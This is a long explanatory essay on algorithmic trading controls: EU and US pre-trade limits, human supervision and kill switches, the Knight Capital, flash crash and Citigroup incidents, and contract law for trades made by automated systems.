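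A throttle that low would suit a program that normally trades 20 times an hour. If the program normally traded 100 times a second, somebody would have to restart it every two seconds. With a throttle of one trade, the firm would be back to approving each trade. The firm therefore has to set the throttle well above the program's normal activity and accept whatever money a fault could lose before the throttle stops the program.

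All these figures compare the price paid with the price at the start and leave out what happens to the shares later. If the firm is left with 100,000 shares and the price falls to $45, it loses another $500,000, and no limit on the price of an order could have prevented that.

### Who may override a block

A firm sometimes wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, for example when a client does intend to buy an unusually large number of shares. RTS 6 allows this only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk management function must verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it. Orders outside the parameters therefore need individual approval, which is practical because there are few enough for people to examine.

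ESMA says firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends that they also have soft blocks. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can override it. The briefing suggests requiring an active step before the override, such as retyping the order's details, because people easily click through a warning without reading it.

Traders may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit behind it. Any change to the limit should involve risk and compliance staff. Traders also may not avoid the block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones. ESMA does not count a control as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can let a blocked order through. This test is sensible because a trader who is losing money or badly wants a trade is the most tempted to raise the limit.

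### The broker's limits in the United States

US law addresses the same temptation by giving brokers control of the limits. Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a member. By 2010, some brokers were letting clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, without any checks. Traders called this "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended it with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

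The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives an example of a runaway program. It sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. By then it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order is worth only $6,000, so a limit on the size of single orders would not stop the program, but a $10 million cap on their total value would stop it in less than two seconds.

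The rule therefore requires both kinds of limit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that exceed price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". SEC staff explain what this means in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). Only the broker may adjust a client's credit limit during the day. It may use software from an exchange or another supplier, but the supplier must be independent of the client. The broker can hand some regulatory checks, but never the financial limits, to a client that is itself a registered broker, and it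 remains responsible for all the controls.

The controls also have to stop an order before it reaches the exchange. Some firms asked about sending the order and immediately cancelling it, or scrambling it so the exchange could not process it. The staff rejected both methods. A cancellation can arrive too late, as market makers' cancellations usually did in the London races.

Several commenters on the proposed rule wanted exchanges to run the checks, so that every order on a market would face the same test. The SEC decided that brokers should be primarily responsible, although they may use an exchange's tools. Relying on exchanges alone is difficult in practice because each one checks only the orders it receives. A broker that sets a client's limit at $10 million could split it into $2 million on each of five exchanges. This would keep the client's total within the limit, but the client could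 be blocked on one exchange after using only a fifth of its credit.

The EU and US rules are now similar on who controls the limits on clients' orders. ESMA expects a firm that gives clients direct access to run its own checks on their orders and to keep sole authority over the settings, even if the clients have checks too. The EU rules are more specific about which checks are needed. The US rule does not name message limits or repeated-execution throttles, though the SEC staff expect market makers' controls to prevent excessive quoting. The US rule also does not cover futures, while the EU's Article 15 covers all financial instruments.

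A US broker may raise a limit that has blocked an order if that is appropriate in the circumstances, but must document why. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guidance page from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, this certification is based on periodic testing of the controls. The page also refers to a rule requiring people who design or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies to register, so the regulator knows who some of the people deciding how a program behaves are.

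Britain and the EU have not changed the substance of their controls in 2025 or 2026. In the UK text of the European Commission's regulation, known as RTS 6, the current wording of Article 15 dates from January 2021. Article 9, on the annual self-assessment, changed on 23 October 2025, mainly to refer to the FCA's own rulebook instead of another EU regulation, and firms have essentially the same duties as before. This is probably part of a wider tidying-up, since Angeloni's *FCA unveils consultation into repealing MiFID organisational requirements* reported a plan to move such requirements into the FCA Handbook with little practical change. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 143* (2026) lists the rules its board made in June and July 2026, and none amends RTS 6. In the EU, ESMA's briefing of February 2026 interprets the regulation without changing its text.

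### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's August 2025 review gives some idea of how firms apply these rules. The regulator chose firms of different sizes and read each one's latest self-assessment under RTS 6, along with the validation report and supporting documents. It then requested more data and met the firms to look into particular areas.

The FCA concluded that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Most had adjusted the limits to the type of algorithm and asset. Many routed every order through an internal server that ran the checks, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, and some firms had brought in external auditors to examine them.

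Testing varied more. The better firms simulated trading often, tested against periods of market stress, and quickly added new ones. Others tested against a narrow range of conditions or had no written procedure. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's simulations. Some firms concentrated on whether a program worked and mostly waited until it had traded to consider whether it might break conduct rules.

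Most worryingly, some firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the pre-trade controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how those controls worked. A limit can keep blocking orders when nobody is in charge of it, but it is then hard to describe as a person's decision about today's trading, because someone may have chosen the number years ago for a different market.

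The review is limited as evidence because it covered ten firms and began with documents they had written about themselves, and because the FCA did not publish how many had each weakness. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are formal confirmations that they would make improvements. It disclosed that number in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), an answer to a freedom of information request, and said it had made no further data requests since finishing the review. ESMA reached a similar view after a separate exercise in 2024, which followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. It found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that their practices differed and were "not always robust".

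### What the limits leave to the program

If the controls work, a firm can be sure that no order exceeds a set size or is priced more than a set distance from the reference price. If it also caps total trading, it can calculate the most that the program could overpay relative to a fixed price. The firm can do this without understanding the strategy, because the checks only compare numbers.

For the same reason, the checks don't distinguish a good order from a bad one of the same size and price. The program with a 2% collar and a cap of 100,000 shares might buy all 100,000 at $50 each, an hour before a takeover bid or an hour before the company announces a large loss, and its orders would pass either way. They would also pass if the program bought shares that another of the firm's programs was selling, or bought at a fair price for no good reason. Price and size limits don't detect manipulation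 either, for which RTS 6 requires a separate surveillance system.

Tighter limits would block some of these trades, but also some good ones. A collar narrow enough to block every overpriced purchase would also block the market maker's new bid after good news. ESMA asks firms to collect statistics on how often each control is triggered, which can help them find limits that are too tight. A limit that never blocks anything is harder to judge, because the program may be working properly or the limit may be far too loose.

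Someone who sets a 2% price collar and a 100,000-share cap on a $50 stock has accepted a possible overpayment of at least $100,000, even if she has not calculated it. Neither EU nor US law sets the figure for her, but SEC staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a particular credit or capital threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. A broker could hardly show this unless someone had worked out what the program could do within the threshold.

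## Can people step in while the program is trading?

The faulty program in the earlier example bought 50,000 shares a second at a dollar too much each, and none of its orders broke a limit. A cap on its total purchases would have stopped it after two seconds. Without the cap, the firm would have overpaid by $50,000 a second until somebody noticed, worked out what was wrong and switched the program off.

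EU and UK rules require firms to have people ready to step in while a program is trading. Official accounts of incidents in the US futures market in 2010, at Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup in 2022 describe in detail what can go wrong when people try to intervene.

### What supervisors must be able to do

Article 16 of RTS 6, the European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, requires a firm to monitor all algorithmic trading under its trading code, including its clients', in real time whenever the firm is sending orders. The trader in charge of the program must monitor it, and so must risk staff who do not report to that trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach these people at any time. The firm must also test its contact procedures so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

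The firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. The faulty program would have sent 500 orders in that time. This requirement is worded the same way in the text the European Commission originally adopted and in the current UK version. Exchanges face the same limit under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7. According to its preamble, an alert should come as close to instantly as is technically possible. Neither regulation sets a deadline for what people do next. RTS 6 only requires remedial action "as soon as possible" after the alert.

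Firms must also be able to calculate their exposure in real time and compare their own trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers. If those records arrive in real time, firms must compare them in real time too. The comparison can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the firm's own records, such as a program miscounting what it has bought.

Every firm must have a kill switch to stop the trading, which can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on any or all exchanges. The firm must also know which program and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. A supervisor can then stop one program and leave the others running.

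A kill switch cancels unfilled orders, so it would do little on its own about the faulty program, whose orders fill almost as soon as they arrive. The program would also keep sending new orders until somebody shut it down or disconnected it. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down a program and a policy on when to use the kill switch, and to test their emergency plans every year.

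The firm must be able to shut a program down without causing disorderly trading, which can be difficult. For example, an arbitrage program may have bought futures but not yet sold the matching shares. If a supervisor stops it then, the firm is left holding the futures and will lose money if prices fall. Somebody has to sell the futures or complete the trade by hand.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the firm's alert arrives exactly at the five-second limit. The later times in this table are invented but assume competent staff at their desks.

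| Time since the fault | What happens | Shares bought | Overpayment so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | The alert appears | 250,000 | $250,000 |
| 15 seconds | A supervisor has noticed and read it | 750,000 | $750,000 |
| 75 seconds | She has found out which program is responsible and that its orders are wrong | 3.75 million | $3.75 million |
| 105 seconds | She has reached somebody who can authorise a shutdown | 5.25 million | $5.25 million |
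| 110 seconds | They have stopped the program | 5.5 million | $5.5 million |

An instant alert would have saved $250,000. The minute of diagnosis cost $3 million, and finding somebody with authority cost another $1.5 million.

The firm could tell its supervisors to stop the program first and investigate afterwards. They would then sometimes stop a program that was working properly. Suppose that each needless stop costs $100,000 in lost business, and call the probability that the alert is genuine *p*. Stopping first is cheaper on average if

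*p* × $3,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $100,000

This is true whenever *p* is above about 3%, so the supervisor should stop the program even if she thinks the alert is probably false. She is unlikely to work this out in the ten seconds after an alert, so the firm has to decide in advance and give her the authority to act alone. The answer is different for a slow program, such as a TWAP program that buys 167 shares a minute. It can do little harm while somebody investigates, and an unnecessary stop might leave the client's order unfinished.

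### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its SMARS router split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces a fault in the router back nine years.

Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the router's servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each parent order so that it would stop once the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting code to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

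In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

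When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not send this information to the router.

Knight had already had a warning. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, some orders for pre-market trading set off 97 automatic e-mails to a group of staff. The e-mails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

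When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades from several sources, including trades that the firm's systems could not match to an order. Because of this mix, they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. The monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

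The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The firm's unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the trading within a second.

Knight had no procedures telling staff what to do in such an emergency. It left the problem mainly to its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. It was reasonable to suspect the newest code, but the old function was still on those servers, and removing the new code caused more incoming orders to activate it.

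In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold across 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought across 74 others. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight lost over $460 million on these positions. If the loss had built up evenly, shutting off the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. That estimate is uncertain because much of the loss depended on the prices at which Knight could later close the positions.

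The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident, and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live quotes. It corrected that system but did not check whether others could fail in a similar way. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

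### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At Knight, the router did something that nobody had intended. The program at the centre of the 2010 flash crash followed its instructions.

It traded the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, jointly investigated the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page collects their reports, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main findings at length.

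At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no price or time limit.

The 9% setting was meant to keep the program's share of the market small. But volume is a poor guide to demand, since it also rises when frightened traders sell to one another. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell about 900 in the next. If panic then raised the volume to 50,000, it would aim to sell about 4,500, even though the price was falling and buyers were leaving. A minimum price would have stopped the program from selling below that price, however high the volume rose.

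The program sold about 35,000 contracts in roughly 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

A supervisor at the fund company who checked only whether the program was keeping to its 9% target would have had no reason to stop it. To see a reason to, she would also have had to watch the market and decide that the instruction had become a bad one. RTS 6, which came later, requires EU and UK firms to monitor for signs of disorderly trading, so their staff must check more than whether each program is following its instructions.

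### The five-second pause

The computer at CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, halted trading at 2:45:28. It was set to pause trading automatically if a cascade of stop orders would have moved the price by more than six index points. A stop order to sell becomes active once the price falls to a chosen level, so a fall can trigger sales that push the price down further and trigger more stop orders.

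During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then restarted trading with an auction, as it did each morning. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to recover. By 3:08, it was nearly back to its level before the fall.

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, gave the pause much of the credit because it had let traders supply new buy orders. The company also said that the futures and the equivalent stock-market investments had fallen almost in step until the pause, after which the futures stopped falling while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept going down.

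That comparison is decent evidence that the pause helped, though CME was praising its own system. The pause also came when the price was at an extreme, so some buyers might have returned anyway. These explanations are hard to tell apart with only one such pause.

CME's five-second pause was long enough for a person to read a short message, but not to investigate a crash. Most of the new orders probably came from programs, or from people who already wanted to buy. The CME staff who had chosen the pause's length and six-point threshold beforehand had the most influence on it.

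A pause on one market may not stop disruption on another. This pause did not cover individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and exchanges later cancelled many of them.

EU exchanges must now have automatic mechanisms that can halt or constrain trading at any time during trading hours. Under RTS 7, they must also have procedures for people to override the mechanisms' settings when necessary. An exchange must be able to suspend a firm's access. It must also be able to cancel the firm's unfilled orders if the firm asks and cannot cancel them itself, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. The exchange can therefore step in when a firm has lost control of its own systems, but it sees only the orders that reach it and may not know what the firm was trying to do.

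### Did the selling program cause the crash?

The official account is that the large sale, in an already nervous market, triggered the crash. In their preliminary report, however, the regulators said that the fall in the futures might have been a result of the wider turmoil, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

Nanex, a market data company, disputed the finding about the program. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Nanex argued that the program's orders had waited for buyers instead of taking the best price available, and that most of its sales came after the market had hit bottom. The official figures are compatible with the second claim, since they leave about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts to sell after the pause. The first claim is doubtful, because a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues,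 found that about half of the seller's orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available.

Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. If arbitrage traders stop trading between markets, a large seller can reach only the buyers on a single market. The evidence, described in an INSEAD Knowledge article, is that prices for the same stock no longer matched across exchanges just before the crash, and the stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash.

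Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, was also active that day, using a program to place large sell orders that he did not intend to trade, a practice called spoofing. According to Hedgeweek's summary of the court order, these made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the order book. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and that the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. But he cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about five minutes before the pause, and he did not admit to causing the crash alone.

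High-frequency traders got much of the blame. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account's trades in the contract and found that these traders bought and sold in the same pattern relative to prices as on the three previous days. The short-term intermediaries, including slower market makers, never held more than 6,000 contracts net between them, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Keeping their holdings small presumably protected the firms, but it also meant that none of them would keep buying for long as the price fell.

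This study is not fully independent of the official report. Everyone who wrote the study had worked for or with the CFTC or another US financial authority, and the regulators drew partly on an early version of it.

These explanations are compatible. A very large sale would do more damage if spoofing had already distorted the order book, and more still if arbitrage traders had stopped linking that market to others. The evidence of the program's settings is stronger than the evidence of how much they contributed to the crash. The program had no price limit, which is consistent with every explanation, and that was a poor choice even if the crash would have happened anyway.

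### Citigroup's basket order, 2 May 2022

The Citigroup incident began with a typing mistake that a person had several chances to correct before any trading started. On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket (a group of shares traded together) to offset part of the risk from a client's trade.

The software let the trader enter either the basket's value in dollars or the number of units of an index. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended $58 million.

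The trader then checked the order's value in a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. This was the number the trader was looking for, apart from the minus sign, which one might expect on a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56, a warning box appeared with 711 messages, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. One warning should have shown the basket's total value, but it showed that the value could not be found because market data were missing.

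A final confirmation box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", and Citigroup's trading system began selling the shares with a VWAP program.

Automatic controls stopped most of the order:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks before the final confirmation | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
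| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | 283 partly filled | $1.4 billion |

Together, these controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, partly through luck. The seven orders that the trading system did not accept failed because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday. They would have gone through on an ordinary day.

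The VWAP program also limited the damage by spreading the sales over the day. It sold about $1.7 million of shares a second, so in nearly 14 minutes only a small part of the remaining order reached the market. If it had sent the whole order at once, nobody could have cancelled it in time.

Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader had intended and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

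A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the order before any of it reached the market. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a $4 billion block since 2013, but the firm had not extended it to London. London's hard block on individual orders was $2 billion, far more than the intended value of the whole basket, $58 million. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. At 5%, the control would have suspended more orders.

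### Why Citigroup's supervisors did not stop it

Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, the trading system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on scheduled leave and had handed the job to a desk that usually monitored clients' orders. When staff on that desk saw the market fall, they telephoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why. The alerts about their own firm's orders were available on a monitoring screen at the time.

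A separate team monitored for disorderly trading. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's other main regulator of large banks, found in its *Final Notice* (2024) that the team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trading had stopped. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

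The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen that should have shown a positive exposure of just over $1 billion showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 9:10:30.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, for a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines were reduced by 30% because the firm settled. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly raised concerns about the firm's trading controls and the firm's own reviews had also found weaknesses.

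The same notice describes an earlier, smaller incident in which people did respond to an alert, and their response caused a loss. In May 2018, a client wanted to move a large holding from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup planned to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so the orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both as too large. Monitoring staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it into smaller orders, and sent one to buy 2 million shares with no price limit. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

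The staff had done what the alert seemed to require, but their software did not show that the two orders belonged together. Knight's technicians also had incomplete information when they removed the working code. When a supervisor knows only that something is wrong, stopping the program is usually safer than repairing it or resending its orders.

### How much can failures prove?

Knight and Citigroup kept records detailed enough to show where the time went.

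| | Knight Capital | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic warning | 89 minutes before the market opened | Before any trading |
| First clear alert that trading was abnormal | None; the tool relied on people watching it | Within seconds |
| Somebody saw an unexpected position | At the market opening | After about 10 minutes |
| The trading stopped | After about 45 minutes | After about 14 minutes |

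In both cases, the computers produced useful information long before people acted on it, so a limit stricter than five seconds would have made almost no difference. Citigroup needed somebody to read its alerts. Knight's staff saw the problem almost at once, but they needed an instruction to disconnect the router.

These cases cannot establish that human supervision rarely works, because regulators publish long reports about disasters, not about faults caught early. If a supervisor notices a fault after ten seconds and stops the program, the firm may lose a few thousand dollars and no outsider will hear of it. If supervisors caught 99 of every 100 serious faults, the public record would contain only the one they missed, and it would look much the same as if they had missed them all.

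Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows about Power Peg will notice its name in an e-mail, while somebody at Knight saw a routine message about a function the firm had not used for nine years. The SEC and the FCA both identify single checks that would or could have prevented the incident. They are probably right, but a firm has to choose its safeguards before it knows which fault will occur.

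Citigroup's order shows that approving each trade does not guarantee that errors are caught. A person can look at a total thousands of times too large and approve it, even with plenty of time to read and no competitor to beat. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats per-trade approval as the safest form of oversight. But the trader was confirming an order they had just typed and probably expected it to be right. A second person without that expectation might have noticed $196 billion. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often independent approval fails.

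Comparing safeguards within one incident is more informative, because they faced the same mistake. At Citigroup, automatic controls stopped about $418 billion of the basket, the monitoring teams stopped none of it, and the trader who made the error cancelled what was left. This is good evidence for hard limits against absurdly large orders, but weaker evidence about a program that trades ordinary amounts for a bad reason, since a size limit would let its orders through and only a person might question them.

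Accounts of failures also don't show the downsides of being more careful. If every firm halved its limits and stopped its programs at the first alert, there would be fewer disasters but many more interruptions to sound trading. To judge whether that was worthwhile, a regulator would need to know how often firms use their kill switches, how many of those stops are needless, and how many faults people catch early. Firms could supply much of this from their own logs. ESMA already asks them to keep statistics on how often their pre-trade controls are triggered, and similar figures for human interventions would be more useful than another detailed account of a disaster.

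## Is a party bound by a trade that no person saw?

Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012 because it had to honour trades that nobody at the firm had meant to make. Stopping a program does not undo the trades it has already made, so it matters whether those trades are contracts.

A contract normally requires each side to agree to its terms, which is called assent. In most deals, somebody on each side has read or heard the terms first. Suppose that at 2:14 p.m. a broker's TWAP program, while filling the pension fund's order for 50,000 shares, buys 167 of them at $10.02 from the market maker's program. The fund wanted the shares by the end of the day for no more than $10.50 each, and the market maker wanted to keep quoting prices two cents apart. Nobody at either firm or at the broker knew that this contract would be made, what the price would be or who would be on the other side.

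Traders assume that trades no person saw are binding, but courts have had few chances to explain why. Scholz wrote in 2017 that there was practically no case law on high-frequency trading and contract. She attributed this partly to the industry's own regulation and partly to the same firms dealing with each other repeatedly. Lawyers therefore have to work out the answer from cases about other machines, statutes on electronic contracts and the rules of exchanges.

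### Machines that are open for business

In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal considered a contract between a driver and the company that ran an automatic car park. When Francis Thornton drove up to the entrance, which had no attendant, a light turned from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. The ticket referred to conditions posted inside the building, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries to customers. Thornton was later hurt in an accident there, and the company relied on that condition.

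Lord Denning reasoned that the company had made an offer by presenting the car park as open for business, and that Thornton had accepted it by driving in. The contract was complete before Thornton could read the ticket, so the condition came too late. Nobody at the company knew Thornton had arrived, but the company had installed the machine and opened the gate to anyone who would pay.

This reasoning applies easily to the market maker, whose program offers shares to anyone on the exchange. But the case is only indirect authority, because the company never denied that it had a contract with Thornton and instead argued that the contract included one more term. The company had also chosen its prices in advance and put them on a notice, whereas nobody at the market maker chose the price of $10.02.

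*Software Solutions Partners*, an English High Court case from 2007, is closer to trading. The company supplied software that let insurance brokers deal with insurers electronically, and the court accepted that an insurer could be a party to a policy made this way even though nobody at the insurer had looked at the application. The dispute was about VAT. According to Taxation's *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007), the customs authority had first ruled that the software could assess and accept risk on the insurers' behalf, and later said that the company's services were not exempt from the tax.

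In both cases, the owner of the machine had agreed to a rule, and later events created a contract under it. The market maker also agreed to a rule when it set how its program would quote. When the program bought 2,000 shares and then posted a bid of $9.98, it was applying a rule that a person had chosen, although nobody typed the bid.

| Machine | What its owner settled in advance | What its owner did not know |
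|---|---|---|
| Automatic car park | The price and the notice at the entrance | Who would park, and when |
| Insurance software | The criteria for accepting a risk and setting a premium | The customer's details, and so the premium |
| Market maker's program | The rule for setting quotes | The state of the market, and so the price |
| "Black box" trading program | An objective and some limits | How the program would get from the data to a price |

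For machines further down the table, the owner's decision to install one is weaker evidence of agreement to the contracts it makes. The owner of a black box still chose to use it, but cannot explain how its prices follow from anything the owner decided.

### US statutes on electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute for US states to adopt. Scholz counted 47 states that had adopted it by 2017, but New York, the centre of American finance, was not among them. Under Section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what the agents did or reviewed the resulting terms. An "electronic agent" is a program or other automatic means that acts without a person's review. The statute does not give an electronic agent the duties of a human agent.

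According to the drafters' official comment, the intention needed for assent comes from programming and using the machine. This generalizes the reasoning of the car park case and makes it hard to argue that a trade is not binding merely because no person saw it happen.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which covers interstate and foreign commerce, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. An action is attributable when the law treats the program's action as that of a particular person or firm. Other law, not E-SIGN, determines when that is so.

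Neither statute gives a complete answer for shares. Both exclude transactions to the extent that certain parts of the Uniform Commercial Code govern them, including the part on investment securities. That part mainly covers how securities are held and transferred, so it may leave assent to ordinary contract law. UETA also applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, and would easily do so for two firms that connected their computers to an exchange.

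### The UN Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Like UETA, the Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it. In the accompanying guide for lawmakers and judges, UNCITRAL (2025) says that automated contracting is already common in the trading of financial instruments and that the Model Law applies there, subject to financial regulation.

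Article 1 of the Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". Because of the word "necessary", a program still meets the definition when people are merely watching it. If a program could not send an order until a trader accepted it, the order would probably fall outside the Model Law, though ESMA would still call it algorithmic if a computer had picked the price. ESMA wants firms to control what their computers do, while the Model Law addresses doubt about assent, which hardly arises when a trader has accepted the order.

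Under Article 5, a court may not deny that a contract is valid or enforceable solely because no person reviewed or intervened in its formation. The same rule applies to each step, such as an offer or an acceptance. Article 1 adds that a system may be deterministic or non-deterministic, so a program that varies its orders at random is treated the same as one with fixed rules.

The phrase "on the sole ground" limits Article 5. Suppose two firms agree that any trade between them above $10 million needs a trader's confirmation, and their programs then make one for $12 million without it. The guide says a court could still refuse to enforce such a contract, because the firms had required human involvement. Article 5 also does not make every automated trade a contract. A judge must still find an offer, an acceptance and whatever else national law requires.

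It is unclear whether any state has enacted the Model Law. The overview of enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) issued on 1 September has columns for older model laws, up to one from 2022, but none for this one. This suggests that few if any states had reported enacting it, but does not rule out an enactment. Commonwealth states may enact it in future. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in a Canadian online legal magazine, describes a new text meant to help member states adopt the more recent UN model laws, including this one.

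The lack of enactments matters less for simple programs than for complicated ones. A 2005 UN convention already recognises contracts made by automated systems. When the commission adopted the Model Law, the convention was in force in 18 states, and more than 30 had enacted its main provisions in their own law. In *From Code to Consent*, Kern argues that the earlier UN texts don't adequately address the autonomy of AI, and that differences between national laws hinder cross-border trade.

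### Whose trade is it?

The purchase of 167 shares may be a contract, but that does not settle who the buyer is. Article 7 of the Model Law attributes the program's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

Several people could claim, or deny, being that person. The guide tells judges to look for whoever has the strongest link to the action, in light of all the circumstances. It lists factors that may matter, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operational parameters and who benefits from the action. Applied to the purchase at 2:14 p.m., they might come out like this:

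| | Deployed the program | Controlled its parameters | Benefits from the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | No | In part: the share, the total quantity, the deadline and the $10.50 limit | Gets the shares |
| Broker | Yes | In part: the choice of TWAP and its settings | Earns a commission |
| Company that wrote the program | No | No | No |
| Exchange | No | No | Earns a fee |

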